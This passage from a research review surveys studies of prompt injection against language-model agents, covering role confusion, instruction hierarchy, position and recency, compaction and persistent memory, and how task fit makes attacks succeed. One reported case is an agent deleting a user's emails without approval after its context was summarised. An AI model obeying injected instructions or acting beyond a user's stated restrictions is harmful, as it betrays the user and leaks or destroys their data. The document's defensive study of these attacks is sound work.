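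They argue that current models resist injections by recognising attacks. In their view, resistance must come from either this ability or role perception, and the probes show that role perception is poor. Models also score almost perfectly on standard sets of attacks, yet people who keep adjusting their attacks succeed nearly every time, as one would expect if models had learned particular patterns.

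Wang and colleagues provide direct evidence that training can produce this. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on a published method for teaching models to rank roles. Their test prompts told the model when to refuse a request, and the user then made such a request. They also added a sentence telling the model to ignore the restriction, either to the user's message or to the system message. The original model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, so training had made it more resistant to the added sentence and less sensitive to who was speaking.

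When a system message states a restriction and then cancels it, though, the right response isn't obvious, and refusing may be reasonable. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read as either data or an instruction, and the correct response treated it as data. The training included no attacks for the model to memorise, yet the share of one type of attack that it resisted rose from 10% to 90%.

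But when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the output hardly changed. The model had learned to treat certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced the problem and raised resistance to one set of hijacking attacks from 33% to 72%. The model then turned out to rely on another shortcut, how close something was to the beginning of the text.

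Newer models show some of the same signs. *IH-Benchmark* tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between a user's request and an instruction in a tool's output. On average, the models followed the user's request 77.7% of the time when the planted instruction called for an unauthorised action, but only 49.8% when it called for a change in the answer's language or format. For GLM 5, the figures were 91.8% and 38.0%. The tool's output has no authority in either case, so a model that judged instructions only by their source should do equally well on both. The gap suggests that many models respond to how dangerous a request looks.

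The form of the injected instruction also mattered. Average compliance with the user's requirements fell from 75.4% to 69.6% when formatting made the instruction appear to be outside the tool's data, as role confusion would predict. But Grok 4.20 did much better against the most overt version, which told it to set its task aside (77.2%), than against the plainest one (50.6%). This looks more like recognition of an attack than role confusion.

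Ye and colleagues' argument is weakest where it assumes that a model can resist an injection only by remembering similar attacks or by reading the tag correctly. An assistant might do neither and still not forward the agenda, because forwarding it has nothing to do with summarising the inbox. That reasoning is close to the judgement that OpenAI asks of its models. The success of persistent attackers also doesn't prove that models perceive roles poorly, because a model could perceive them fairly well and still fail against someone who searches until they find a text that misleads it.

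The evidence for this claim is also weakest for the models that best resist injection. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every test of planted instructions in *IH-Benchmark*, regardless of their content or presentation. Good role perception could explain this result, but the model might instead have learned to recognise the benchmark's limited range of templates. Ye and colleagues cite a May 2026 study in which automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% of the time against GPT-5.4. Outsiders cannot apply role probes to these models to find out why attacks succeed or fail.

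Ye and colleagues have another reason to want role perception. A model that protects its user by treating every request to upload a file as suspicious also treats the user's own requests that way. A model that could tell whether a request came from the user would avoid this trade-off.

### Conflicts between system and user instructions

If models misjudge sources, they probably also fail to put the developer's instructions ahead of the user's. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models 1,200 prompts that combined an everyday writing task with two incompatible requirements, such as at least ten sentences and fewer than five. One requirement was in the developer's system message and the other in the user's message. Given a single requirement, the models met it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the two conflicted, the average share of answers that met only the system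 message's requirement ranged from 9.6% for Qwen2.5-7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o-mini. For the larger GPT-4o, it was 40.8%.

The models often followed their own biases. When nothing in the prompt gave either requirement priority, all six favoured lowercase over capitals and at least ten sentences over fewer than five. They differed on word count, with Qwen2.5-7B strongly favouring answers under 50 words and Llama-3.1-8B favouring answers over 300. They mentioned the conflict in only 0.1% to 20.3% of answers. When GPT-4o mentioned the conflict, it almost never followed the user's requirement alone, but it met neither requirement in about half of these answers.

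Geng and colleagues then numbered the two requirements and stated in the user's message which one should take priority. Obedience to the system's requirement rose from 7–47% to 52–81%. So these models could follow a ranking fairly well when it was written out in the prompt, but the role tags did not convey the same ranking to them. The experiment can't show whether the models failed to register the tags or registered them without giving the system message priority.

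These models date from 2024, and the requirements concern only format and wording. *IH-Benchmark*, which covers different and broader tasks, reported an average of 84.6% for conflicts between system and user. Averages also hide differences between models. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that the system tag's effect on obedience grew with model size in the Gemma 4 family, from −3 percentage points in the smallest model to +19 and +45 in the larger ones.

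In one of their results relevant to role confusion, putting an instruction in the system message raised gpt-oss-20b's obedience to it by 20 points. In the same model, Ye and colleagues found that a system tag placed partway through a text hardly affected how system-like the text registered on their probe, while an early position affected it greatly. The probe's score may therefore not capture all of the system message's influence on the model's behaviour.

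The score partly predicts which instruction a model follows. Ye and colleagues took 160 cases of conflicting instructions from Geng and colleagues' prompts and measured how strongly the input registered as system text and as user text in gpt-oss-20b. The ratio of the two predicted whether the model would follow the user's instruction with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction based on the number of tokens.

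### Perception or obedience

A model that follows the wrong instruction may have misjudged where it came from, or it may have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. Ye and colleagues argue that the model misjudges the source, because its hidden states already resemble those of the imitated role before it answers. Other studies have found failures that look more like the second kind.

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on prompts containing two conflicting requirements. In some prompts, one requirement came from the system and the other from the user. In others, a large majority supported one requirement and a minority supported the other. For each prompt, Zeng calculated how strongly attention to each requirement pushed the model towards the first token of its answer. The two requirements pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of system–user conflicts and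 16.4% of majority–minority conflicts. The system's requirement contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of cases, while the majority's contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71.0%.

Zeng concludes that the model detects conflicts between system and user but doesn't resolve them in the system's favour. The claim about detection is doubtful, because two incompatible requirements could push in opposite directions even if the model registered both as coming from the user. The comparison does show that a claim of majority support, which is just more text, affected this model far more than the system tag did.

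Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They trained probes to detect whether an agent had just encountered an injection. According to Gupta and Tembey's summary of the Qwen3-8B results, the probe correctly flagged 634 turns that contained an injection. In 47.0% of these, the model explicitly noted the risk but still took an action that did nothing to guard against it. In another 30.9%, it didn't discuss the risk.

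Gupta and Tembey also report a similar split in work by Qin and colleagues, who studied six models. One probe detected the presence of an injection almost perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Among the attacks, its score predicted less accurately whether the model would follow the injected instructions (0.707), while a probe trained on that outcome reached 0.953. A clear sign of an injection in a model's internal state therefore doesn't necessarily determine how the model responds.

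These results are compatible with role confusion, because a model could detect a suspicious instruction in a text while its hidden states still represented the instruction as the user's rather than the tool's. But they are evidence against the stronger claim that injections succeed simply because models can't distinguish imitated instructions from real ones. Clearer boundaries between roles would probably help a model like Qwen3-8B, but in nearly half of the flagged turns it had already identified the danger and continued anyway.

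## Position in the context and the effect of recency

People who write prompts often say that when instructions conflict, the model follows the last one. If they are right, attackers have an advantage, because outside text usually enters the context after the developer's and user's text. The recency effect is the tendency of later text to have more influence than earlier text. But "later" can mean at least four things, and evidence for a recency effect in one sense may not apply to another.

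In the inbox example, the shop's sentence is in the last paragraph of the newsletter, which is the last of the three emails in the tool result. The assistant makes no other tool call before answering, so the sentence is close to the point where the model starts writing its answer.

If the assistant opens the calendar and two attachments before it writes the summary, the sentence is still late in its document and in the tool result, but it belongs to an early step, and thousands of tokens may separate it from the summary. However, an agent writes something after every tool result, even if only the next tool call, so each piece of outside text is briefly the newest text in the context.

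### Possible causes

Under causal masking, a model processes each token using only that token and earlier ones. When an injected instruction comes after the user's request, the model processes it in light of that request, perhaps as an addition or a correction. But masking can also favour early text, such as the notice before the student's answer in Li and colleagues' grading study, because the model can use it when processing every later token. Order therefore matters, but masking alone does not determine whether earlier or later text has the advantage.

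Positional encoding could favour text near the point of writing. The comparison of queries and keys ignores word order unless the model supplies it. Many models do so with rotary encoding, which treats each query and key as a series of number pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, a single pair adds this to the attention score:

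r cos((m − n)θ + φ)

Here θ is the pair's rotation speed, while r and φ depend on the query and key before rotation. Position enters only through the distance m − n. The pairs rotate at different speeds, so contributions that reinforce each other at short distances tend to cancel at long ones. This can give nearby tokens an advantage, but a head can also learn to attend to distant text.

Some models also have local layers, which can attend only to a window of recent tokens. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured attention to injected text in six open models. Two of them, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-E4B, alternate local layers with global ones, which can attend to the whole context. The injected text's share of attention, relative to the surrounding document, fell to nearly zero in the local layers and rose sharply in the global ones.

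Training could also produce a recency effect. Developers train chat models on conversations in which a good response answers the newest message and people often correct themselves, so a model may learn to prioritize the latest request. Researchers could test this explanation directly by comparing a model's preferences before and after chat training. *The Illusion of Role Separation* provides indirect evidence that training can create a preference for a position, although the preference it found was the opposite of a recency effect. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B came to rely on how close text was to the beginning of the input.

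*Lost in the Middle* (2023), the best-known early study of position, found that models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long context and worst when it was in the middle. The study tested whether models could find and use a relevant fact, but an injection succeeds only if the model also follows the instruction it finds.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that distance matters. They studied compaction, in which an application replaces a long conversation with a summary, usually written by a model. They placed a user's restriction at the beginning, middle or end of a conversation and checked whether the summary kept it. With most of the methods they tested, the summary kept later restrictions more often.

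The researchers then shortened the conversation from 100,000 tokens to 50,000. Restrictions at the beginning and in the middle, now closer to the instruction to summarise, survived more often, but those at the end, which were already close to it, did not. If the total amount of text were the only problem, shortening the conversation should have helped in all three positions. This suggests that closeness to the point where the model starts writing matters, at least for summaries.

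### The same text in 36 places

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, tested the position of injected instructions on a much larger scale. They built 30 long tasks for agents, ten each for coding, tool use and workflows. The coding tasks combined several programming exercises in one project. The tool-use tasks each joined six to eight tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, such as bank payments, travel bookings and email. The workflow tasks used GitHub, the chat service Slack, the team wiki Confluence and the issue tracker Jira.

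The tasks included 36 surfaces, or kinds of places where an agent encounters text, such as a README file, a calendar entry or a product review. The researchers placed an injected instruction at the start, middle or end of each surface and kept its text identical when comparing placements. The attacks had 24 harmful goals, such as sending money to an attacker or deleting a file. Programs, not language models, checked whether the attack had succeeded.

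The study counted only runs in which the agent had read the injected text. Suppose an agent opens a poisoned file in 40 runs out of 100 and obeys the injected text in 20 of those 40. The attack succeeds in 20% of all runs, but in 50% of the runs where the agent read the text. Without this correction, a surface could seem safe only because agents rarely read it.

The researchers tested eight agents, each running on a different model. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed at most 2.6% of the injections they read in any area, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 67.0% in coding and 65.3% in workflow. The comparison of positions comes from only one model in each area:

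| Area | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Workflow | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |

Injections at the end of the context succeeded most often in all three areas, but the advantage varied widely. In tool use, the success rate was 11.7 percentage points higher at the end than at the start, and nearly all of that increase came between the middle and the end. In workflow, the rate more than doubled, but from a very low base. In coding, the difference between start and end was only 0.4 points, too small to support any conclusion about recency.

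Even when the injected instruction was at the end of a surface, GPT-4o failed to carry it out in nearly half of the tool-use runs. Across all positions, GPT-4o ignored the instruction in 81.3% of its failures, tried but failed to carry out the attack in 18.0%, and explicitly rejected the instruction in 0.7%. GPT-5.4 explicitly rejected the instruction in 33.2% of its failures and ignored it in the rest.

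### Early and late steps

If recency worked across steps, the last surface an agent reads would be the most dangerous. Guo and colleagues tested this on one workflow task with four surfaces. They wrote a version of the user's request for each of the 24 possible reading orders and ran GPT-5.4 on all of them, with five harmful goals and three positions within each surface, for a total of 1,440 runs.

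The conditional success rate was 6.8% when the agent read the poisoned surface first, 3.5% when second, 5.4% when third and 4.9% when last. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped, so reading order had no clear effect. With rates this low, the test could easily have missed a small effect, but the results don't support the idea that later steps are more dangerous.

In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect across an agent's steps. They used language models to generate simulated applications and tasks that took an agent about 16 steps on average. Injections succeeded more often when the agent could encounter them at the earliest possible step than at the second earliest or a random one. But within a single tool result in the same applications, injections worked best in the last field that an attacker could write to.

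An instruction that an agent reads early stays in the context for the rest of the task, so the agent has more chances to act on it. An agent that reads the same instruction near the end may already have finished its work. Later injections may also fail because the agent never reaches them. Mou and colleagues chose places that the agent had visited when no attack was present, but it might take a different route in the real test. Guo and colleagues' conditional rate avoids this problem. The timing result also comes from a single type of attack.

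In Guo and colleagues' coding experiments, injections succeeded less often in longer tasks. GPT-5.4 followed 23.8% of the injections it read in single exercises, 12.2% in tasks that combined two or three, and 10.7% in tasks that combined four or five. Longer tasks add legitimate work and text that compete with the injection, although the extra steps may also give an agent more chances to obey it.

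### The surface effect

The surface containing the instruction mattered more than the instruction's position within it. In the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction 2.6 times as often, on average, in a README or TODO file as in a code or data file. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect, meaning that agents behave as though they trust some parts of their surroundings more than others. They observed the agents' behaviour and did not measure anything like trust inside the models.

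The average conceals large differences between goals. Most of the gap comes from two of the seven harmful goals in coding:

| Harmful goal | README | TODO | Code file | Data file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every file in the project | 86% | 61% | 19% | 30% |
| Add a database function open to SQL injection | 79% | 59% | 11% | 28% |
| Copy the system's account file | 17% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Write selection code that favours certain groups | 0% | 4% | 10% | 5% |

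When the goal was biased selection code, instructions in the code file succeeded most often. For the three remaining goals, the rate never exceeded 2% on any surface. An instruction may therefore work best where it seems to belong. Some extra deference to documentation is reasonable, since programmers often want an agent to follow a README.

Each task also encouraged this deference by first asking the agent to get to know the project and skim the relevant files, including any documentation. An agent could take that as permission to act on what the documentation recommended. The request probably also led many agents to read the README early, and the researchers did not randomise the reading order in the coding tasks. Some of the documentation effect could therefore come from agents reading it early.

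In tool use, GPT-4o followed 55% to 64% of the injections on web pages and in reviews, depending on the group of goals, but only 19% to 36% of those in emails. To compare surfaces directly, the researchers kept the wording and the position at the end fixed and moved the text from a random surface to the available one with the highest success rate in earlier runs. The success rate rose from 25.6% to 34.7% in one set of test cases and from 38.8% to 77.1% in another.

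The most dangerous surface varied by agent. In tool use, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to shared documents and calendar entries than to web pages. In coding, it opened the README and TODO files in fewer than 5% of runs, so its rates for those files are based on very few cases. A ranking of surfaces measured on one model may therefore not apply to another.

### Other position experiments

The 2024 AgentDojo paper had already reported that injections near the end of a tool's output worked best against GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues' tool-use result comes from the same model on tasks built from the same benchmark, so it is only partly independent of the earlier finding.

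*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection in long documents rather than in agents. The model reviewed a paper, screened a résumé, reviewed a code change or summarised an email thread. The attacker wanted a favourable verdict or, in the email task, a link in the summary. The position test used Llama-3.1-8B, 100 documents per task and one type of attack, in which the attacker poses as someone in authority.

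Results differ in two studies of persistent memory, in which an assistant keeps notes from one conversation to the next. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, put an instruction into short quiz questions and counted how often an agent saved it to memory. They tested the agents OpenClaw and Claude Code, each running on several models. Pulipaka and colleagues tried to make assistants save a false memory about the user by inserting an attack before a document, after it, or at three points inside it. The figures below from their study are for false memories about the user's beliefs and preferences.

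| Study | Test | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| Liu and colleagues | Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Liu and colleagues | Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | Résumé screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Huang and colleagues | OpenClaw | 73.3% | 66.7% | 59.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Code | 87.8% | 83.0% | 86.7% |
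| Pulipaka and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 | 6% | 58% | 3% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 3% | 8% | 4% |

The code-review result is the strongest sign of a position effect in the table, but it does not show that injections work especially well at the very end. Nearly all of the increase came from moving the injection from the front to the middle, a change that had brought no improvement with GPT-4o in Guo and colleagues' tool-use tasks. With 100 documents, chance could produce differences as large as those for email, and résumé screening could not show any effect because every attack succeeded.

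When LongPIBench moved an injection within a résumé or paper, it also changed the type of section the injection appeared in. In the résumés, "front", "middle" and "end" meant the education section, the work experience and a footnote. In the papers, they meant the introduction, the methods and the conclusion. A model may treat a footnote differently from an education section regardless of where each one appears. The code review task isolated the effect of position better because it used the first line, the middle and the last line of the code.

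Huang and colleagues' OpenClaw results go against a recency effect, but they are very noisy. The spread around each average was between 32 and 43 percentage points, far more than the 14-point difference between the start and the end. The texts were also only a few lines long, so even the start was close to where the model began writing.

In Pulipaka and colleagues' position test, Kimi K2.6 showed almost the reverse of the U-shape in *Lost in the Middle*. The attack's success rate was 61% a quarter of the way into the document and 53% three quarters of the way in, but close to zero before or after it. False memories meant to change the assistant's actions had lower rates but a similar pattern, with 12% to 16% inside the document and at most 2% outside it. GPT-5.5 was much more resistant at every position, and where the attack was placed made only a modest difference.

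These figures come from a special case in which the assistants used a defence that marks outside text and the attack took that defence into account. Text just outside the document's natural boundaries might look more suspicious under such a defence, or the attack might work better when ordinary text surrounds it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The same paper compares attack positions on six open models in its standard set-up. The attack succeeded in 263 of 750 attempts when placed at the end of the document, and in 238 of 750 when placed at a random position. The end position worked better in four models, worse in one and no differently in gpt-oss-20b, which never saved the false memory. Yet in gpt-oss-20b the attack received more than twice as much attention at the end as at a random position, so a late position can increase attention without making the model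 follow the injected instruction.

### What survives of "the last instruction wins"

At most, these experiments show that within one piece of outside text, an instruction at the end usually succeeds about as often as it would at the start, and sometimes much more often, if the wording, surface, channel and model stay the same. This does not mean that an injected instruction beats the user's request because it comes later. The finding also does not apply to the order of steps, where the evidence shows either no clear effect or an advantage for early text.

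The effect of an injection's channel, meaning whether it arrives in the user's request or in a document, can easily be mistaken for the effect of its position. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested five models that turned industrial documents, such as safety data sheets, into structured records. Injections succeeded in 73.2% of attempts when the researchers added them to the end of the prompt, and in 57.0% when they hid them at a random place in the source document. The rates for instructions to ignore part of the original task were 58% and 37%. Recency may explain these gaps, but so may the channel, because text at the end of the prompt can pass for part of the user's request, while text inside a document is more clearly material to work on.

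Guo and colleagues' coding experiments show that the channel carrying an injection can matter more than how late it appears in the context. When the injected text was at the end of the user's request or in a tool description, both of which the model reads before any file, GPT-5.4 followed it in 97% to 100% of cases for each of the four goals in the table above. It followed the same text in a README file, which comes later in the context, in 0% to 86% of cases, depending on the goal.

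The effect of position also depends on the model. GPT-5.4 followed only 0.3% of the injections it read in the tool-use tasks, so position could have made almost no difference there. A large position effect in an older or smaller model, such as GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, may be a poor guide to a newer one that ignores nearly all injections.

An attack's success can depend on the position it was written for. Wang, Jia and Gong (2025) note in *ObliInjection* that harmless text after an injection greatly weakens attacks that assume the injection comes last. A test that uses only such an attack will find a strong recency effect partly because the attack was written to come last. The evidence gives some reason to repeat the user's task after outside text, but the benefit is likely to vary with the same conditions.

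### Why long system messages may weaken

The developer's system message comes first, so it gets further from where the model is writing as the context grows. Another problem, unrelated to recency, is that the system tag does little to mark text as system text in gpt-oss-20b. Using their role probes, Ye and colleagues found that Systemness, or how strongly text registers as system text, depends much more on an early position than on the tag.

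A plausible reason is that the system message nearly always opens the context during training, so a model can recognise system text by its position and has little need to learn what the tag means. A rule several thousand tokens into a long system message has the same tag as the opening but appears much later, so it should register less strongly as system text. The same would apply to a new system message that an application inserts halfway through a conversation.

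This does not establish that models disobey the later parts of long system messages, because a rule at the end is also closer to where the model writes its reply, which could partly make up for the rule's lower Systemness. To find out which influence is stronger, researchers would need to put the same rule at different positions in a long system message and measure whether models obey it.

The amount of outside text can affect whether an attack succeeds, even when the instructions stay the same. Liu and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign 8B, a model trained to resist injections, on the paper-review task. No attacks succeeded when the input contained only the abstract, but 78% did when it contained the full paper. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the extra text diluted the signals the model relies on or because the positions changed.

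### What compaction does to early constraints

Compaction can remove an early instruction. Wang and colleagues' compaction study included an experiment similar to the inbox example. A user asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the application replaced it with a summary. The user then sent a short message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

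Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary omitted the user's restriction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails without approval in 28 of those (37%). It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) in which the summary kept the restriction.

Repeating the restriction in the user's first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. A missing or distant instruction can't explain the remaining violations, because the restriction was in the newest user message. This is one of the clearest counterexamples to "the last instruction wins", taken literally. The summary may have described deletion as the task so firmly that the restriction didn't override it.

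The researchers also tested 15 different restrictions in chats, tool use and long research tasks. On average across the summarising methods, 17% of the restrictions survived. A simple method that keeps the five most recent turns lost nearly all the restrictions stated at the beginning. With GPT-5.4-mini, the only closed model they used for summarising, survival ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the kind of conversation. Summaries of shorter conversations kept more restrictions, with survival reaching about 90% for tool-use conversations of 10,000 tokens.

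The result matters for prompt injection, although no attacker took part in these experiments. A user may have said at the start that the assistant must never forward company documents. If the summary omits this, an injected instruction to forward one no longer conflicts with anything from the user in the model's context.

Wang and colleagues propose keeping restrictions out of the summary. A small model reads each user message and copies any lasting restriction into a separate list, which the application adds to the end of the compacted context. More than 90% of restrictions survived in all three settings, and the main model chose the compliant answer in 93% to 96% of test questions, up from about 54%. Because the small model reads only the user's messages, text from a tool should not enter the list unless the user pastes it in.

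Persistent memory can similarly preserve an attacker's instruction, because the application can load it into a new conversation however long ago the agent first read it. Huang and colleagues measured how often a saved instruction still led the agent to leak information after five unrelated tasks. The rate fell from 96.7% to 93.3% in one calendar test on Claude Code, and from 36.7% to 10.0% in an email test on OpenClaw. An application that uses both compaction and persistent memory could therefore lose a user's restriction and keep an attacker's instruction, although neither study tested the two together.

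## Specific instructions and vague ones

Attackers often have little control over where their text appears in the context window, but they can choose what to request and how precisely. When specific instructions are compared with vague ones, "specific" can refer to three different properties. Specificity in the strict sense is how fully an instruction states the action, object and details. Task fit is how closely an injected instruction relates to what the user asked for. Task narrowness is how tightly the user and the developer have defined the legitimate task, which the attacker doesn't control.

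| Property | Low, in the inbox example | High, in the inbox example |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | The newsletter asks the assistant to share anything useful with the shop | The newsletter names the agenda, the forwarding and the address |
| Task fit | The newsletter wants an email forwarded, but the user wants a summary | The newsletter wants the shop's offer at the top of the summary |
| Task narrowness | The user says "deal with my inbox" | The user asks what time the meeting starts |

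The original newsletter's instruction is very specific, but it fits the task badly because summarising an inbox doesn't involve forwarding anything. A vaguer instruction to make the shop sound good would fit better, because the summary has to describe the newsletter somehow.

### Open-ended and narrow applications

The broadest evidence on task narrowness comes from Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*. They combined 37 applications, 185 injected tasks and 21 ways of wording the attack, producing 143,745 queries. Thirty of the applications used real system prompts from GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that people build and share, and the other seven were standard laboratory tasks, such as detecting spam or correcting grammar. A language model judged an attack successful if the answer addressed the injected task and did not refuse it.

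The main experiments used three models from 2024, including Llama-3-8B. An appendix repeats them on the newer GPT-5-mini, with the same pattern:

| Attack success rate | Llama-3-8B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Real applications | 32.04% | 28.3% |
| Laboratory tasks | 11.86% | 6.62% |
| Injected tasks that usage policies allow | 48.44% | 43.14% |
| Injected tasks that break usage policies | 13.29% | 10.26% |
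| Simple attack wording | 39.71% | 32.05% |
| Complex attack wording | 24.63% | 21.74% |

The most vulnerable applications had no particular subject. On Llama 3, attacks succeeded about 63% of the time against a chatbot that plays an affectionate anime girlfriend, and 53% to 58% of the time against two applications that prescribe only the format or length of answers. They succeeded 6% of the time against a spam detector that may answer only "spam" or "not spam". A real application with a narrow job, converting descriptions of web requests from one technical format to another, also had a low rate, so the difference between real and laboratory prompts does not fully explain the gap.

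Cui and colleagues suggest that a model in an open-ended application has little reason to see a new request as out of place, so it can mistake an injected task for a second request from the user. This is plausible, but the real prompts were also much longer and more varied than the laboratory ones, and the laboratory tests covered only seven tasks, each with a single user input. The study also left out tools. In its worked examples, the injected text directly follows the user's words with no tag between them, which makes it especially easy to mistake for a second request. This is closer to text a user has pasted into a chat than to an email fetched by a tool.

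One defence they tried, a sentence telling the model not to follow any instruction unrelated to the task, supports their explanation. In a test with fewer injected tasks, it reduced attack success on Llama 3 from 14.93% to 8.18% for the laboratory tasks, but only from 33.36% to 28.10% for the real applications. Such a rule is of little use to a model whose task is to chat about anything.

### Simple and complex wording

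The simple and complex attacks contained the same 185 requests and differed only in the text around them, so comparing them does not test specificity. A simple attack was the request alone or with a short lead-in. Complex attacks included role-play stories, emotional appeals and a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised.

Cui and colleagues suggest that the simple versions did better because safety training has probably covered many of the elaborate ones, and because a plain request looks more like something a user would type. The scoring may also have lowered the success rate of the complex versions. In some of them, the attacker asked the model to quote the request or write an essay about it, but the researchers counted an answer that merely repeated the request as a failure, even if the model had followed the attacker's wording exactly.

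The same study provides further evidence that attention doesn't explain obedience. The researchers used the focus score from *Attention Tracker* to measure Llama 3's attention to the original instruction. For permitted requests injected into laboratory tasks, the average score was 0.474 with simple wording and 0.360 with complex wording, compared with 0.631 without an attack. The complex attacks drew more attention away from the original instruction but succeeded less often.

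### Tasks that leave decisions to outside text

A task can have a clear subject and still leave the agent to find out what to do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the user tasks from three parts of the AgentDojo benchmark by how much the user leaves to outside content. In a fully specified task, the user states the action and all its details, such as a new postal address to put on file. In a "param-open" task, the user states the action but the agent must look up a detail, such as the amount on a bill. In an "action-open" task, the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says, such as everything on a to-do list.

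With no defence in place, the benchmark's standard attack had these success rates:

| User's task | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Param-open | 63.9% | 54.6% |
| Action-open | 87.5% | 83.3% |

When a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the user gives the list authority, so the agent can't dismiss an instruction merely because it appears there.

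The size of the effect is uncertain because only four of the 57 tasks were action-open. Three of those four, and none of the fully specified tasks, came from the benchmark's Slack section, which is unusually easy to attack. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported that 92% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded there, perhaps because attackers control much of what the tools return. The differences in the table therefore partly reflect differences between applications. Ma and colleagues report that the ordering largely holds within each application, though with few cases in each group.

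They also tested a second benchmark, AgentDyn, and found the same ordering for GitHub and shopping tasks but not for everyday errands. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, success rates for errands were above 66% however much the user had specified. In the logs, the agent made similar tool calls for all the errands and so read similar amounts of injected text. Its behaviour varied more between types of task in the other applications. Precise requests may therefore help partly because the agent reads less outside text, as well as because it becomes better at rejecting what it reads.

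A narrow instruction can also do harm if it covers only part of the job. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested models that screen email for phishing. When the system prompt focused on whether the sender's address matched the links, GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1% of one class of phishing message, because it relied almost entirely on that sign. The result shows that a developer can make a model easier to fool by narrowing its task. It doesn't measure prompt injection, because the messages were meant to deceive the screener and didn't have to contain instructions for it.

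### Telling an agent where to look

A user can also narrow a task by telling the agent where to find the answer. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in a larger study of web agents, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. They built 630 combinations of task and injection on copies of six popular sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link to the attacker's site. The average success rate across six models was 25%, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

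For the test of location, they used the copy of LinkedIn. The user wanted to know where a job candidate was allowed to work, and either told the agent to check the About section of his profile or told it only to check the profile. The researchers placed the injection in one of four places and combined the results for three open models:

| Place of the injection | User names the About section | User names only the profile |
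|---|---|---|
| A random post | 1% | 4% |
| The candidate's own post | 7% | 9% |
| The About section | 59% | 52% |
| The recommendations | 20% | 29% |

Naming the About section made attacks in that section more successful in all three models. It made attacks less successful everywhere else, though the differences for the two kinds of post are small. The paper gives no margins of error for this test.

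These rates include runs in which the agent never read the injected text, unlike the conditional rates that Guo and colleagues used to compare surfaces. The simplest explanation is that a specific user instruction keeps the agent away from some of the attacker's text and sends it straight to the rest. The injection's fit with the task may also matter, because some of the benchmark's injections presented the click as a step needed to view the content, which is more believable when the user has just asked for that content. Naming a source helps the user only if the attacker can't write to it.

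### How closely the instruction fits the task

Korgul and colleagues also tested task fit. They took 35 injections for each of two tasks, one on a calendar site and one on a food-delivery site, and changed at most a fifth of the wording so that it referred to the user's task. For example, a general mention of "the content" became a mention of the event the user had asked about. The attacker's goal was still to make the agent click the same kind of planted link or button.

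On the calendar site, the average success rate over six models rose from 3.3% (7 successes) to 18.6% (39). On the food-delivery site, it rose from 6.7% (14) to 16.7% (35). There, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0% to 31.4%, while GPT-5 stayed at 0% and DeepSeek-R1 fell slightly. The researchers warn against generalising from such a small sample. The rewording also made the instruction slightly more specific by naming an object that the original had left general.

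In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on a larger scale, but they also changed the attacker's goal. In one example, a user asks for a public announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. In an unrelated attack, the attacker tries to make the model print a meaningless word instead. In a "near-target" attack, the attacker tries to make it give the wrong starting time in the announcement or include the organiser's private phone number.

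They checked that the near-target goals were closer to the task by measuring the probability a model assigned to each goal as an answer to the user's request, before any attack. The typical gap in log-probability between the attacker's answer and a correct one was 53% to 74% smaller for the goals that introduced an error than for the unrelated goals, depending on the type of task. For the harmful goals, it was 45% to 61% smaller than for the unrelated goals.

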